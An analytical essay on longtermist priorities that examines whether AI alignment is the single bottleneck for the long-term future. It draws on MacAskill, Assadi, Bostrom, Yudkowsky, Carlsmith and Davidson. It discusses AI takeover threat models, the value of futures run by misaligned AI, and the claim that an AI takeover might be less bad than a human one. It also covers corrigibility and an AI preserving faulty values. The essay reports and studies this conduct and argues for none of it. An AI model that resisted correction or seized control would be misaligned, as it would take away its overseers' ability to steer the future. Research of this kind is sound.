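Competition might also erode values before anyone could protect them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi argues that farming was not really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it, though Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history.

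Digital minds could change much faster than human societies. Owners would copy the most productive workers, and each round of copying could favour minds that cared more about work and less about anything else. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, minds might stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage. In space, settlers who put all their resources into reproducing could gradually displace those who used some for other things.

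A small handicap would be enough. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, but one devotes resources to art and therefore leaves 1% fewer descendants in each generation. After 1,000 generations, the other lineage would outnumber it by about 23,000 to one. The losses compound as they do in the erosion of a constitution, but they occur steadily rather than through bad luck.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Most people now live far above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that the fittest way of life has little time to spread. Assadi suggests that both conditions could end if technology levelled off. Incomes would eventually stop growing, population growth could push them back towards subsistence, and the fittest way of life would have enough time to spread.

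He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to spread. Independent powers could agree to ban them. Defence could also become so strong that each group could ignore its competitors. For example, the Andaman Islanders kept their hunter-gatherer way of life partly because farmers could not reach them before ocean navigation improved.

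Agreements without a government are possible, at least on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved along by one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Powerful rivals might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust the code. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that appeared sound but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

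Assadi turns these three safeguards into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. The bound is the probability that there is no world government, multiplied by the probability that coordination fails without one, and then by the probability that defence is too weak without either. Assadi gives no estimates of his own, but if each probability is 50%, the bound is 12.5%. To bring it down to 1%, each would have to fall to about 22%. The bound assumes that erosion is inevitable once all three safeguards are absent, which is open to dispute.

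One reason for doubt is that a patient agent can compete first and enjoy the results later. An AI that wanted to fill a galaxy with art would have as much reason to expand quickly as one that wanted only to copy itself. If it postponed the art until all the territory was owned, and defence was strong by then, it would lose nothing by caring about art. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that values would stop affecting who wins if AI could pursue power equally well whatever its goal. Assadi replies that people might be unwilling to give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

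Preventing erosion has its own dangers. A world government could become a tyranny and, like any singleton, would have no neighbours to correct it. It also might not be permanent. Even a million years is a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable, and if the government then broke up, competition could begin again.

### What else would last

If competition erodes all values, the first self-improving AI will not determine the far future unless it can end the competition. The bottleneck claim therefore depends on lock-in. But the methods that would preserve an AI's goals would also preserve many other arrangements. Two countries could program all their military and police machines to uphold a treaty, and a constitution could have guardians that never retire. The first rule for allocating star systems, if it were preserved, could decide who owns most of the universe.

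Some of these choices may already have been made. MacAskill suggests that America's founders could have shaped the very long run, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds liberal principles into the institutions that follow. Whoever aligned the AI would then be carrying out choices first made in the eighteenth century.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. His estimate is a personal judgement, but it shows how someone can expect early choices to last and still reject the bottleneck claim.

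People could also make a process last without fixing its result. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the idea of lock-in escape velocity to reflection, where a short protected period for deciding what to do could secure a longer one. Later decisions would then determine most of the future's value, as with the limited first AI that Soares describes.

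## Whether the outcome is all or nothing

The fifth premise, Dichotomy, is that the futures in which nothing goes badly wrong are all very good. If this is false, people could gain a great deal by improving those futures, even if one system takes control and its choices last.

### The Maxipok rule

Bostrom derived a rule of thumb called Maxipok from his argument about astronomical waste. Under this rule, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A surviving civilisation that achieves everything it could therefore counts the same as one that achieves somewhat less.

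In *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* (2013), Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that effects on the far future outweigh effects on the present, but objected that this doesn't show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve the far future. Smaller lasting changes, for instance in social norms or political systems, might do more good for the same effort. He rewrote the argument to favour good trajectory changes of every kind, with the prevention of catastrophe as the extreme case. He also observed that astronomical waste can consist of worse lives as well as fewer. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, making every life 1% worse would be as great a loss as removing 10²² of them.

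Bostrom replied that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He thought that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take up this reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* and define Dichotomy precisely. It concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds if, whatever people do, the probability distribution of that difference has two sharp peaks, one at low or near-zero value and one at high value.

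Maxipok then follows if we also assume that people can change the total probability of the bottom cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi state the rule more precisely. They say that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. If "near-best" means 90% of the greatest possible benefit, "close to near-best" might mean 88%.

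Bostrom made a weaker claim than this. He offered a rule of thumb, which can have exceptions and still be more useful than its rivals, and governments that disagree about the ideal society can at least agree not to let everyone die. But people use the bottleneck claim to conclude that only alignment is worth funding, and that conclusion requires the stronger version.

### Two ways an action can help

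*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if none happens, with a catastrophe counting as zero. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which people waste the same time or money. Then:

gain from x = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

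MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with a choice about world government. In their example, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, making the future 5% worse at all later times. If K_b is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the net effect of forming the government is −0.04. Following Maxipok would mean forming it anyway. With these costs, the government is worth having only if it removes a risk greater than 5%, and removing a 10% risk would give a net gain of 0.05.

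Someone who accepts Dichotomy would deny that the choice could arise as described. If every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, then a 5% fall in expected value has to be roughly a 5% chance of a worthless future, perhaps because the government becomes far more oppressive and never falls. That is an existential risk, so following Maxipok would also mean rejecting the government. The example is a counterexample to Maxipok only if a moderate loss can last.

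The formula's existential term can also overstate the value of rescue work. MacAskill, following Philip Trammell, notes that a world in need of rescue is more likely than others to be badly coordinated, so its future will probably be worse than average. But the existential term values rescued worlds at K_b, the average for worlds that would have survived anyway. The trajectory term then turns negative to correct for this, even though the action has made no surviving world worse.

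### Whether good societies become the best

One defence of Dichotomy builds on Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching the best course. Perhaps moral progress carries any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value on to 90%, much as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. This might happen because people eventually discover what is morally right and act on it.

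MacAskill and Assadi answer with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Even if moral knowledge always changed people's motives, the dictator could refuse to hear the arguments. Cultural evolution wouldn't push such a society towards any particular form either, because the society would have no competitors.

An economic version of the defence requires only a weak wish to do good. People get less and less out of spending more on themselves, but each extra unit spent on a moral cause may do as much good as the last. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. They will spend the first million units on themselves and the rest on doing good. With a trillion units, they would give away 99.9999%. Since future people may own whole star systems,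 even slightly altruistic people might spend nearly all their resources on doing good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons why it might not. First, some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand has no limit either. Second, people who spend on moral causes may be wrong about morality, and might fill galaxies with temples to their god.

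These replies show that convergence isn't inevitable, but it could still be common. The dictator is also less of a problem for Dichotomy than it seems, because a defender can put the dictator's society in the bottom cluster and call its permanence an existential catastrophe. That society counts against Dichotomy only if it has middling value, which depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than what a selfish ruler would want. If they are vastly better, indifferent societies fall near zero while societies that aim at the good converge near the top. MacAskill and Assadi mostly assess the defences one at a time, but convergence and a large gap in value are harder to dismiss together than either is alone.

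### Whether value has a ceiling

Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f always rises but levels off towards a maximum.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live as they like, with little suffering among people or animals. Few people would swap a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If those who would refuse are right, no possible future is more than a thousand times as good as this utopia, and a civilisation that spread across billions of galaxies would gain little value relative to its added size.

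This defence works only if the ceiling falls within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach, but far enough above the value of the present world to justify the priority that longtermists give the future. On this view, the value of helping people today also depends on how many happy beings exist elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there are a great many, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve is almost a straight line, so a second happy galaxy adds about as much as the first and the two clusters disappear.

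The argument about badness in *Beyond Existential Risk* is more contentious. In its example, all the resources of the solar system will support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the number of victims ten times greater. MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that ten times as many victims is ten times as bad. If so, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. They infer that badness has no limit, even if goodness does.

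Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible, a future that devoted all of them to suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future would then make human survival bad in expectation, and following Maxipok would be a mistake.

This is one of the paper's weaker replies. People who are drawn to bounded value partly because it stops tiny probabilities of enormous gains from deciding everything will want the same protection from tiny probabilities of enormous losses. They could get it by setting a lower bound on value as well as an upper one. They would then have to accept that adding billions of victims to a large enough hell hardly makes it worse, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

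The ceiling creates another problem for supporters of the bottleneck claim. If the ceiling were within human reach, the first premise would be false. The assumption used to defend Dichotomy would then remove the reason for thinking that everything depends on AI.

### Whether the best is far better than the rest

The remaining defence, which requires neither convergence nor a ceiling, rests on what MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computing material that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is vastly better than anything else people are likely to make, a future that produces it is enormously good and every other future is close to worthless by comparison. They set the threshold at a thousandfold, so among likely uses of resources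 that produce some good, those outside the near-best group must on average yield less than a thousandth as much per unit as the most efficient ones.

The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that the outcome is all or nothing, because future people won't arrange matter at random. Similarly, General Motors makes working cars even though almost every way of putting metal together fails to produce one.

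Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said he would give up ten years of life for the few seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Taken literally, trading ten years for five seconds means that the bliss was about 60 million times better than ordinary life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows a logarithmic law, so doubling the stimulus adds only a fixed amount to the sensation, and there is some evidence that pleasure behaves similarly. Both patterns could be true. Holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one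 baby, and either might be far better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between two options. One guarantees ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The other gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience physically possible, and otherwise ten years no better than being unconscious. If the guarantee seems better, you are treating the best possible experience as less than a thousand times better than the best you have known. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. A predator can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, while nothing can improve them as much in that time, so there was more selection pressure for extreme pain than for extreme joy. Minds with a different origin might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain.

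*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches no conclusion about this defence, and it finds even less basis for a judgement about theories that value beauty or knowledge. Its case against Dichotomy therefore depends on two general objections, which would apply even if valorium were a thousand times better than anything else.

### Dividing the universe among several groups

If different groups settle different parts of space, some may produce valorium while others don't. The table shows how the value of the whole future, as a percentage of the best possible, depends on the share of resources that valorium producers control.

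| Share of resources used for valorium | Value if valorium is 1,000 times better than other uses | Value if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the thousandfold column, value is almost equal to the valorium producers' share, so increasing that share from 30% to 31% would do about as much good as adding one percentage point to the chance that they get everything. A single owner could also spend half a budget on moral causes and half on luxuries. The more the best use of resources is better than other uses, the more these shares matter. The thousandfold assumption was supposed to support Dichotomy, but it makes middling futures an important target.

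The number of groups matters, though. With two or three, the total could be almost anything. With 10,000 groups of equal size, each with an independent 30% chance of producing valorium, the total would almost always fall between 28% and 32% of the best possible. Futures would then form two clusters again, one at zero and one at about 30%, and preventing catastrophe would be the main task unless some action could change the odds for all the groups at once. Spreading better moral views before space settlement might do that.

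Division is a strong objection to Dichotomy on its own, but it has less force against the full bottleneck claim. Under the third premise, one system ends up in control, so there may be no rival groups to share with. Middling outcomes would then have to come from what the singleton itself pursues. It might serve several governments that had agreed on how to divide space, or its training might have given it a mixture of goals that it pursued in proportion. Neither case is far-fetched, since people who build a powerful AI together are likely to bargain over what it does.

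### Uncertainty about which view is right

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good valorium would be. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy, with futures split equally between worthless and best, and a 50% chance to a view on which futures are spread evenly between those extremes. Averaging the two puts a quarter of the probability on worthless futures, a quarter on the best futures and half evenly in between. That person should think middling futures may well happen and should be willing to work on them.

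The average is misleading if far more is at stake on one view than on the other. For example, one project might make a good future one percentage point more likely whichever view is correct, while a second improves surviving futures by three percentage points of the best possible value, but only if Dichotomy is false. If the best futures are equally good on both views, the second project gains 0.015 and the first at most 0.01. If the best futures are 100 times better on the dichotomous view, the first project gains about 0.5 on the same scale, far more than the second. So a person who thinks Dichotomy is probably false might still have to act as if it were true.

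MacAskill and Assadi consider whether any of the three defences raises the stakes in this way. They argue that objective moral facts could exist without societies converging, because people could ignore them. This is their reply to the argument that societies converge only if such facts exist, and that less is at stake if there are none. If value has a ceiling, the best futures are no better than they would be without one, and may be worse. But if the valorium view is true, the best futures really are much better on some ways of comparing moral theories, such as fixing the badness of a stubbed toe as a common unit.

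MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no stopping point. If a view on which valorium is 1,000 times better outweighs one on which it is ten times better, then a view on which it is 100,000 times better will outweigh both, unless people are at least 100 times more confident in the milder view. It seems unreasonable to be so confident about such an obscure question, so ever more extreme views dominate and the expected value has no finite limit. They conclude that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to extreme views.

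That reply shows the method is suspect but doesn't offer a better one. Physics probably also limits how much value a unit of resources can produce, as the paper says elsewhere, so the series may stop. Even then, the most extreme view that physics allows would decide everything. Longtermists who reject that result will have to explain why a similar appeal to huge numbers is acceptable when they compare AI safety with malaria nets.

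### Whether a future run by misaligned AI is worthless

The bottleneck claim also needs a future run by misaligned AI to fall in the bottom cluster. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the classic argument that it would. Yudkowsky says that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories no human could understand, but he thinks it would exist only if something that valued it set out to create it.

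Each of his examples removes one part of human value. A mind with all our values except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that cared about pleasant feelings but not about what those feelings were about might feel that it had made a great discovery, or found a perfect lover, when it had done neither. A system that cared about discovery but not about experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this is possible. He argued that evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty, and that other minds need not share it. Most systems that maximise something would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it.

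Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, looks for a general argument behind these examples. Two sets of values can agree in every familiar case and still disagree about the extremes. If a system searches a vast range of possibilities for the one that scores highest on slightly wrong values, it may find something that is no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples differ from human values in very specific ways. Deleting consciousness from a list of values is a much bigger change than caring about it slightly less.

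The argument may also imply that futures shaped by most humans would be worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no contact with reality. Classical and negative utilitarians think alike in many ways, but if they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with pleasure and negative utilitarians would leave it empty to prevent suffering. People might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he expects a great many humans would do far better than an AI that filled space with paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that other people's futures would be worthless.

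The bottleneck claim is therefore true only if value is fragile enough that a misaligned AI would lose nearly all of it, yet robust enough that an aligned AI would produce something near the best, whichever humans it obeys. Both could hold if human values are close to one another and far from those of any AI. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which is some reason to think so. But developers train AI on human writing and reward it for behaving well towards people, which brings its values closer to human ones by an unknown amount.

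Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking the gap is small enough that an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a person or small group. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good conduct and can monitor an AI much more closely than society monitors any person. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that the AI's other values were bad. A person willing to seize the world is probably much more ruthless than average. Davidson also warns that future systems may get most of their later training from automatically graded tasks such as programming, which reward a drive to finish the job rather than kindness. He thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by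 human standards. He is extrapolating from how chatbots behave in ordinary conversation, and the argument about extremes gives some reason to doubt that an AI deciding how to use galaxies would behave the same way.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* raises a different challenge, based on utilitarian ethics. It argues that a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to favor human preferences over those of AIs. On this view, a universe run by AIs that satisfy their own preferences would also be valuable, so alignment work may well be neutral. The one large exception is that alignment could clearly be beneficial if it makes future beings more likely to be conscious, but the essay says this needs proof.

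If AIs are conscious and enjoy what they do, their future has some value on this view. That value might still be a tiny fraction of the best possible, because an AI with a goal other than wellbeing would produce happy minds only as a by-product, and valorium might be thousands of times better. Human civilisations that pursue wealth or glory would fall short in the same way. For a utilitarian, the important question is whether a civilisation aims at wellbeing, and alignment with human wishes doesn't guarantee that it will.

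In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill wrote that "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future". He reasons that an AI that took power would settle the stars too. He also thinks humans would probably survive, because present civilisation uses only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. It would be enough for a small fraction of AIs to have a slight wish to keep humans alive, whether out of nostalgia, to honour a promise or to run experiments. The survival of a few billion people on one planet would preserve almost none of the future's value if every star system counts equally. But it could be close to a near-best outcome if value has a low ceiling and those people lived well. Some AI takeovers would then fall outside the bottom cluster.

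Suppose that a future run by misaligned AI is worth 30% of one run by humans. Preventing a takeover is then worth 70% as much as it would be if the AI's future were worthless. In the comparison with malaria nets, AI safety would save 700 billion lives per $100 instead of a trillion, which is still far more than the nets would save. But people could also do good by improving the futures in which alignment fails. To include this, the formula for an action's value would need another term, (1 − Pₓ) × (Cₓ − C_b), where C is the expected value of the future given a catastrophe, and the existential term would use K_b − C_b instead of K_b. Davidson gives an example of work that might raise C. Developers could train programming AIs in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how the AIs treat them, so that any system that did take over would be more likely to have decent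 values. Under maxipok, that benefit doesn't count, because the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

### Futures worse than nothing

Some futures would be worse than an empty universe, and MacAskill and Assadi's definition of Dichotomy has no cluster for them. Longtermists call the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering an "s-risk". MacAskill estimates in draft work that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness. Suppose a civilisation used 90% of its resources to produce happiness and 10% to produce suffering just as efficiently. If suffering counted four times as much, this future would be worth half as much as one with all resources used for happiness. If it counted ten times as much, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is usually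 a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because he expects deliberate harm to be rarer than missed opportunities and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain about this.

These futures can also occur when alignment succeeds. Davidson thinks that humans are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge, and an aligned AI would carry out a cruel ruler's orders. Suppose aligned AI has a 95% chance of leading to a good future worth 1 and a 5% chance of leading to a cruel ruler's future worth −10, while misaligned AI leads to a future worth 0. The expected value of aligned AI is then 0.45. Moving one percentage point of probability from misaligned to aligned AI gains 0.0045, while moving one point from the cruel ruler's future to the good one gains 0.11, about 24 times as much. If the cruel ruler's future were worth −20, aligned AI would be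 worse in expectation than misaligned AI, and making it more likely would do harm in expectation unless the chance of such a ruler also fell.

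## Whether other problems can wait for aligned superintelligence

Alignment alone would not stop a cruel ruler from using an obedient AI. Supporters of the bottleneck claim can answer that this problem, like disease, war and bad government, should wait until superintelligence can help with it. The sixth premise is that waiting is safe.

### The argument for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the case for deferral as a dilemma before criticising it. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will benefit from earlier work on space law or voting systems. If it is aligned, it will solve those problems better than people can now. Either way, only alignment needs work today. One commenter on *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gives the same argument and adds that human-level AI is already here, that superintelligence will follow without a pause,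 and that AI will then control the world.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, made an earlier version of the argument. He imagined an AI that learns how proteins fold, orders what it needs by courier and has molecular nanotechnology about a week later. He wrote that such an AI, if its goals were benevolent, could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He thought even curing cancer was too small an ambition for it. The underlying problem is that nobody can program biological cells, and an AI that learned to do so would get rid of cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

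Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for concentrating on one task. Raising $100 million for research is hard, but changing politics around the world is much harder. If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence determines the outcome, one competent group has to succeed only once, and its success "should help solve nearly any other problem".

The ability to move atoms and think creatively would solve most problems in medicine and engineering, but it is less useful when people want different things. An AI can find a cheap way to reach an asteroid, but who gets to own it depends on what governments will accept and on who gives the AI its orders. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes a case in which people already have the knowledge they need. Decades of research have produced better voting methods than plurality rule, such as approval voting, in which people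 vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Hardly any major institution has adopted them, because changing the method changes the balance of power. People in office could also ignore a superintelligence that recommended approval voting.

### Work that AI will overtake

The argument is right about many kinds of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, extra effort now helps only until that AI arrives. Suppose chemists find a useful drug in 2030 that AI would otherwise have found in 2036. If the drug saves 10,000 lives a year, their work saves 60,000 lives, which is a great achievement by ordinary standards. But patients from 2037 onward are no better off, because they would have had the drug anyway.

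*Which questions can't we punt?* applies this reasoning to research on AI strategy. AI will at some point greatly expand humanity's capacity for such research. That could make research done today orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it is useful before then or makes the expansion happen sooner. The post therefore recommends working on questions about the early part of the transition, even if questions about later parts ultimately seem more important.

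This discount may need to differ from the chance that AI help will arrive before anyone needs an answer. If that chance is 80%, a commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* argues, the other 20% of cases need separate thought. Worlds in which help comes late look significantly worse, and people today may have more influence over them, or less. If an answer were worth three times as much in those worlds as in an ordinary one, the right discount would be 40% rather than 80%.

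### Problems that come too soon

Deferral works only if usable help arrives before it is too late to act. Some problems may come sooner. For example, a group could use AI systems well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AIs can take over more easily with help from people who already hold power. If the group succeeds, it will control the superintelligence that comes later, and nobody else will be able to ask that superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

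Other problems arise late but are best dealt with early. Governments are setting laws and norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how large their drone armies are once AI progress accelerates. A superintelligence might draft a better treaty, but by then countries could be unwilling to give up their drones.

Institutions also take years to build. Intelsat, the international project behind the first global communications satellite network, started under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements began five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, 90 years of change would happen in nine years. Better advice might not shorten such negotiations much, because governments would still have to bargain with one another and win support at home. Elections and appointments run on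 similar timescales, so whoever holds office when the acceleration begins may still be in office when it ends.

### Agreements before anyone knows the winner

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that before either country had superintelligence, the United States and China could promise that the winner would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

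This preference follows if a country's utility is concave, meaning each extra share of resources is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose utility is the square root of a country's share, and the winner of a race would take everything. The leader has an 80% chance of winning and its rival 20%. They can race, or agree to divide resources 80/20 whoever wins.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
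| Expected utility from racing | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 |
| Utility from the agreement | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Share worth as much as racing | 64% | 4% |

Both do better by agreeing. The rival would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 is 0.20, and the leader would accept any share above 64%. They could therefore settle on any share between 4% and 36% for the rival.

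After the race, the winner has no reason to agree to share. If the leader wins, it gets a utility of 1 by keeping everything and 0.89 by giving up a fifth, and it no longer needs insurance against losing. If the rival wins, honouring an earlier agreement would cut the rival's utility from 1 to 0.45, so it would be even more tempted to cheat. A promise to share therefore means little unless something forces the winner to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the promise credible would be very challenging, though they hope that AI could help.

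The agreement also depends on both countries judging their chances realistically. If the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it will want at least 81%. If the rival thinks it has a 50% chance, it will want at least 25%. Those demands add up to 106%, so no division satisfies both. A country that valued every extra share equally, like the beings Shulman expected competition to favour, would gain nothing by agreeing. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity for its citizens probably has concave utility, but a group that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with its own way of life may not.

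The same logic applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will do more to protect their chance of getting it.

### Who gets the help, and what kind

People can also influence what help superintelligence gives and when that help arrives. Forethought suggests collecting good data for judging philosophical and strategic reasoning, which could lead sooner to AI that does this work well. Restricted access could delay that help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful public models. If such restrictions remain, the officials making the most urgent decisions may be among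 the last to get good advice from AI.

An AI adviser's character matters as much as its ability, because it might tell a president whatever pleases him or push back as an honest colleague would. Developers will also have to decide what an AI does if it is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, including how sure it must be before it refuses. Even if a superintelligence could answer this question very well, its developers would already have built some answer into it by the time anyone asked.

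*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* turns this into a general objection. An aligned superintelligence must either have fixed values or be "corrigible", meaning it does what its masters say and lets them change its goals. If its values are fixed, its makers have to settle the important moral questions before they build it. If it is corrigible, the outcome depends on its masters, who may not want the problems solved. People can't leave every problem to either kind of superintelligence, so the essay recommends a worldwide moratorium to gain time for both alignment and the other problems.

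Developers might avoid the first half of this objection by specifying a method of moral reflection instead of a list of conclusions. Forethought argues that a good enough method is probably easier to find than good enough values, because a slightly faulty method may correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly faulty values will probably try to preserve them. But Forethought doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they want predictable moral judgements and no political controversy, and because an AI that reaches its own moral conclusions may be harder for people to correct.

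Another possibility is to stop partway. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers developing human-level AI, using it to work on the remaining problems, and delaying superintelligence until people understand the philosophical questions better. This would keep much of the appeal of deferral. But the human-level systems would need to be sufficiently aligned and to refuse unethical tasks however users tried to trick them. Governments would also have to halt development before those systems set off an intelligence explosion, and the pressure to continue may be greatest at that point.

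### Sorting five problems

Most problems have some parts that can wait and others that can't.

| Problem | What needs work now | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Prevention, detection and basic defences | Much of the search for better treatments |
| Seizure of power by humans | Nearly everything | Fine details of later constitutions |
| Status of digital minds | Basic protections and temporary rules | A full theory of their consciousness and political rights |
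| Space law | Limits on early claims and launches | How to divide distant galaxies |
| Ageing research | Studies that take decades, if anything | Most of the search for drugs |

An engineered pandemic could come before any AI able to stop it, so preparation can't wait. Forethought adds that a pandemic is far more likely to kill billions of people without causing extinction than to kill everyone. Such a disaster might destroy existing democracies and leave survivors less trusting and cooperative. Even if civilisation recovered and later aligned a superintelligence, worse governments might control it. Better medicines are easier to defer, but someone has to install detection equipment and stock protective masks before an outbreak.

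A human seizure of power is the clearest example of a problem that can't wait, because it could determine whom the superintelligence obeys. Forethought's proposals include requiring AI to refuse requests to help with a coup, buying military AI from several providers, and limiting even senior executives' access to the most capable systems. Machine learning researchers could also refuse to work for companies or governments that break agreed limits. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs, so they would have to act before superintelligence arrives.

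It is less clear whether the status of digital minds can wait. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, since they could copy themselves quickly and travel between stars more easily than people. Even so, most of the philosophical work can probably wait. Nobody knows which AIs, if any, are conscious, and "one AI instance, one vote" would let the minds that copied themselves fastest decide elections. Early habits are more urgent, because people may get used to owning AIs outright and train them not to ask for rights, which later governments may find difficult to undo. Forethought therefore favours early discussion and explicitly temporary rules. For example, a law on AI rights could lapse after 20 years, or after AIs had done a set amount of computation, unless legislators renewed it. Granting AIs too many rights too soon could make it easier for them to take control, although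 having some rights could give them less reason to try.

If early claims in space could last indefinitely, governments need to prevent a scramble now so that they can take their time deciding how to divide what lies beyond the solar system. Forethought suggests that any new treaty or national law should make travel to other stars conditional on international agreement. It expects little resistance to such a clause, because few officials think anyone will need it soon. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. At that point, the last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years with little change. Resources within the solar system matter too, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country that captured much more of it could outgrow all the others.

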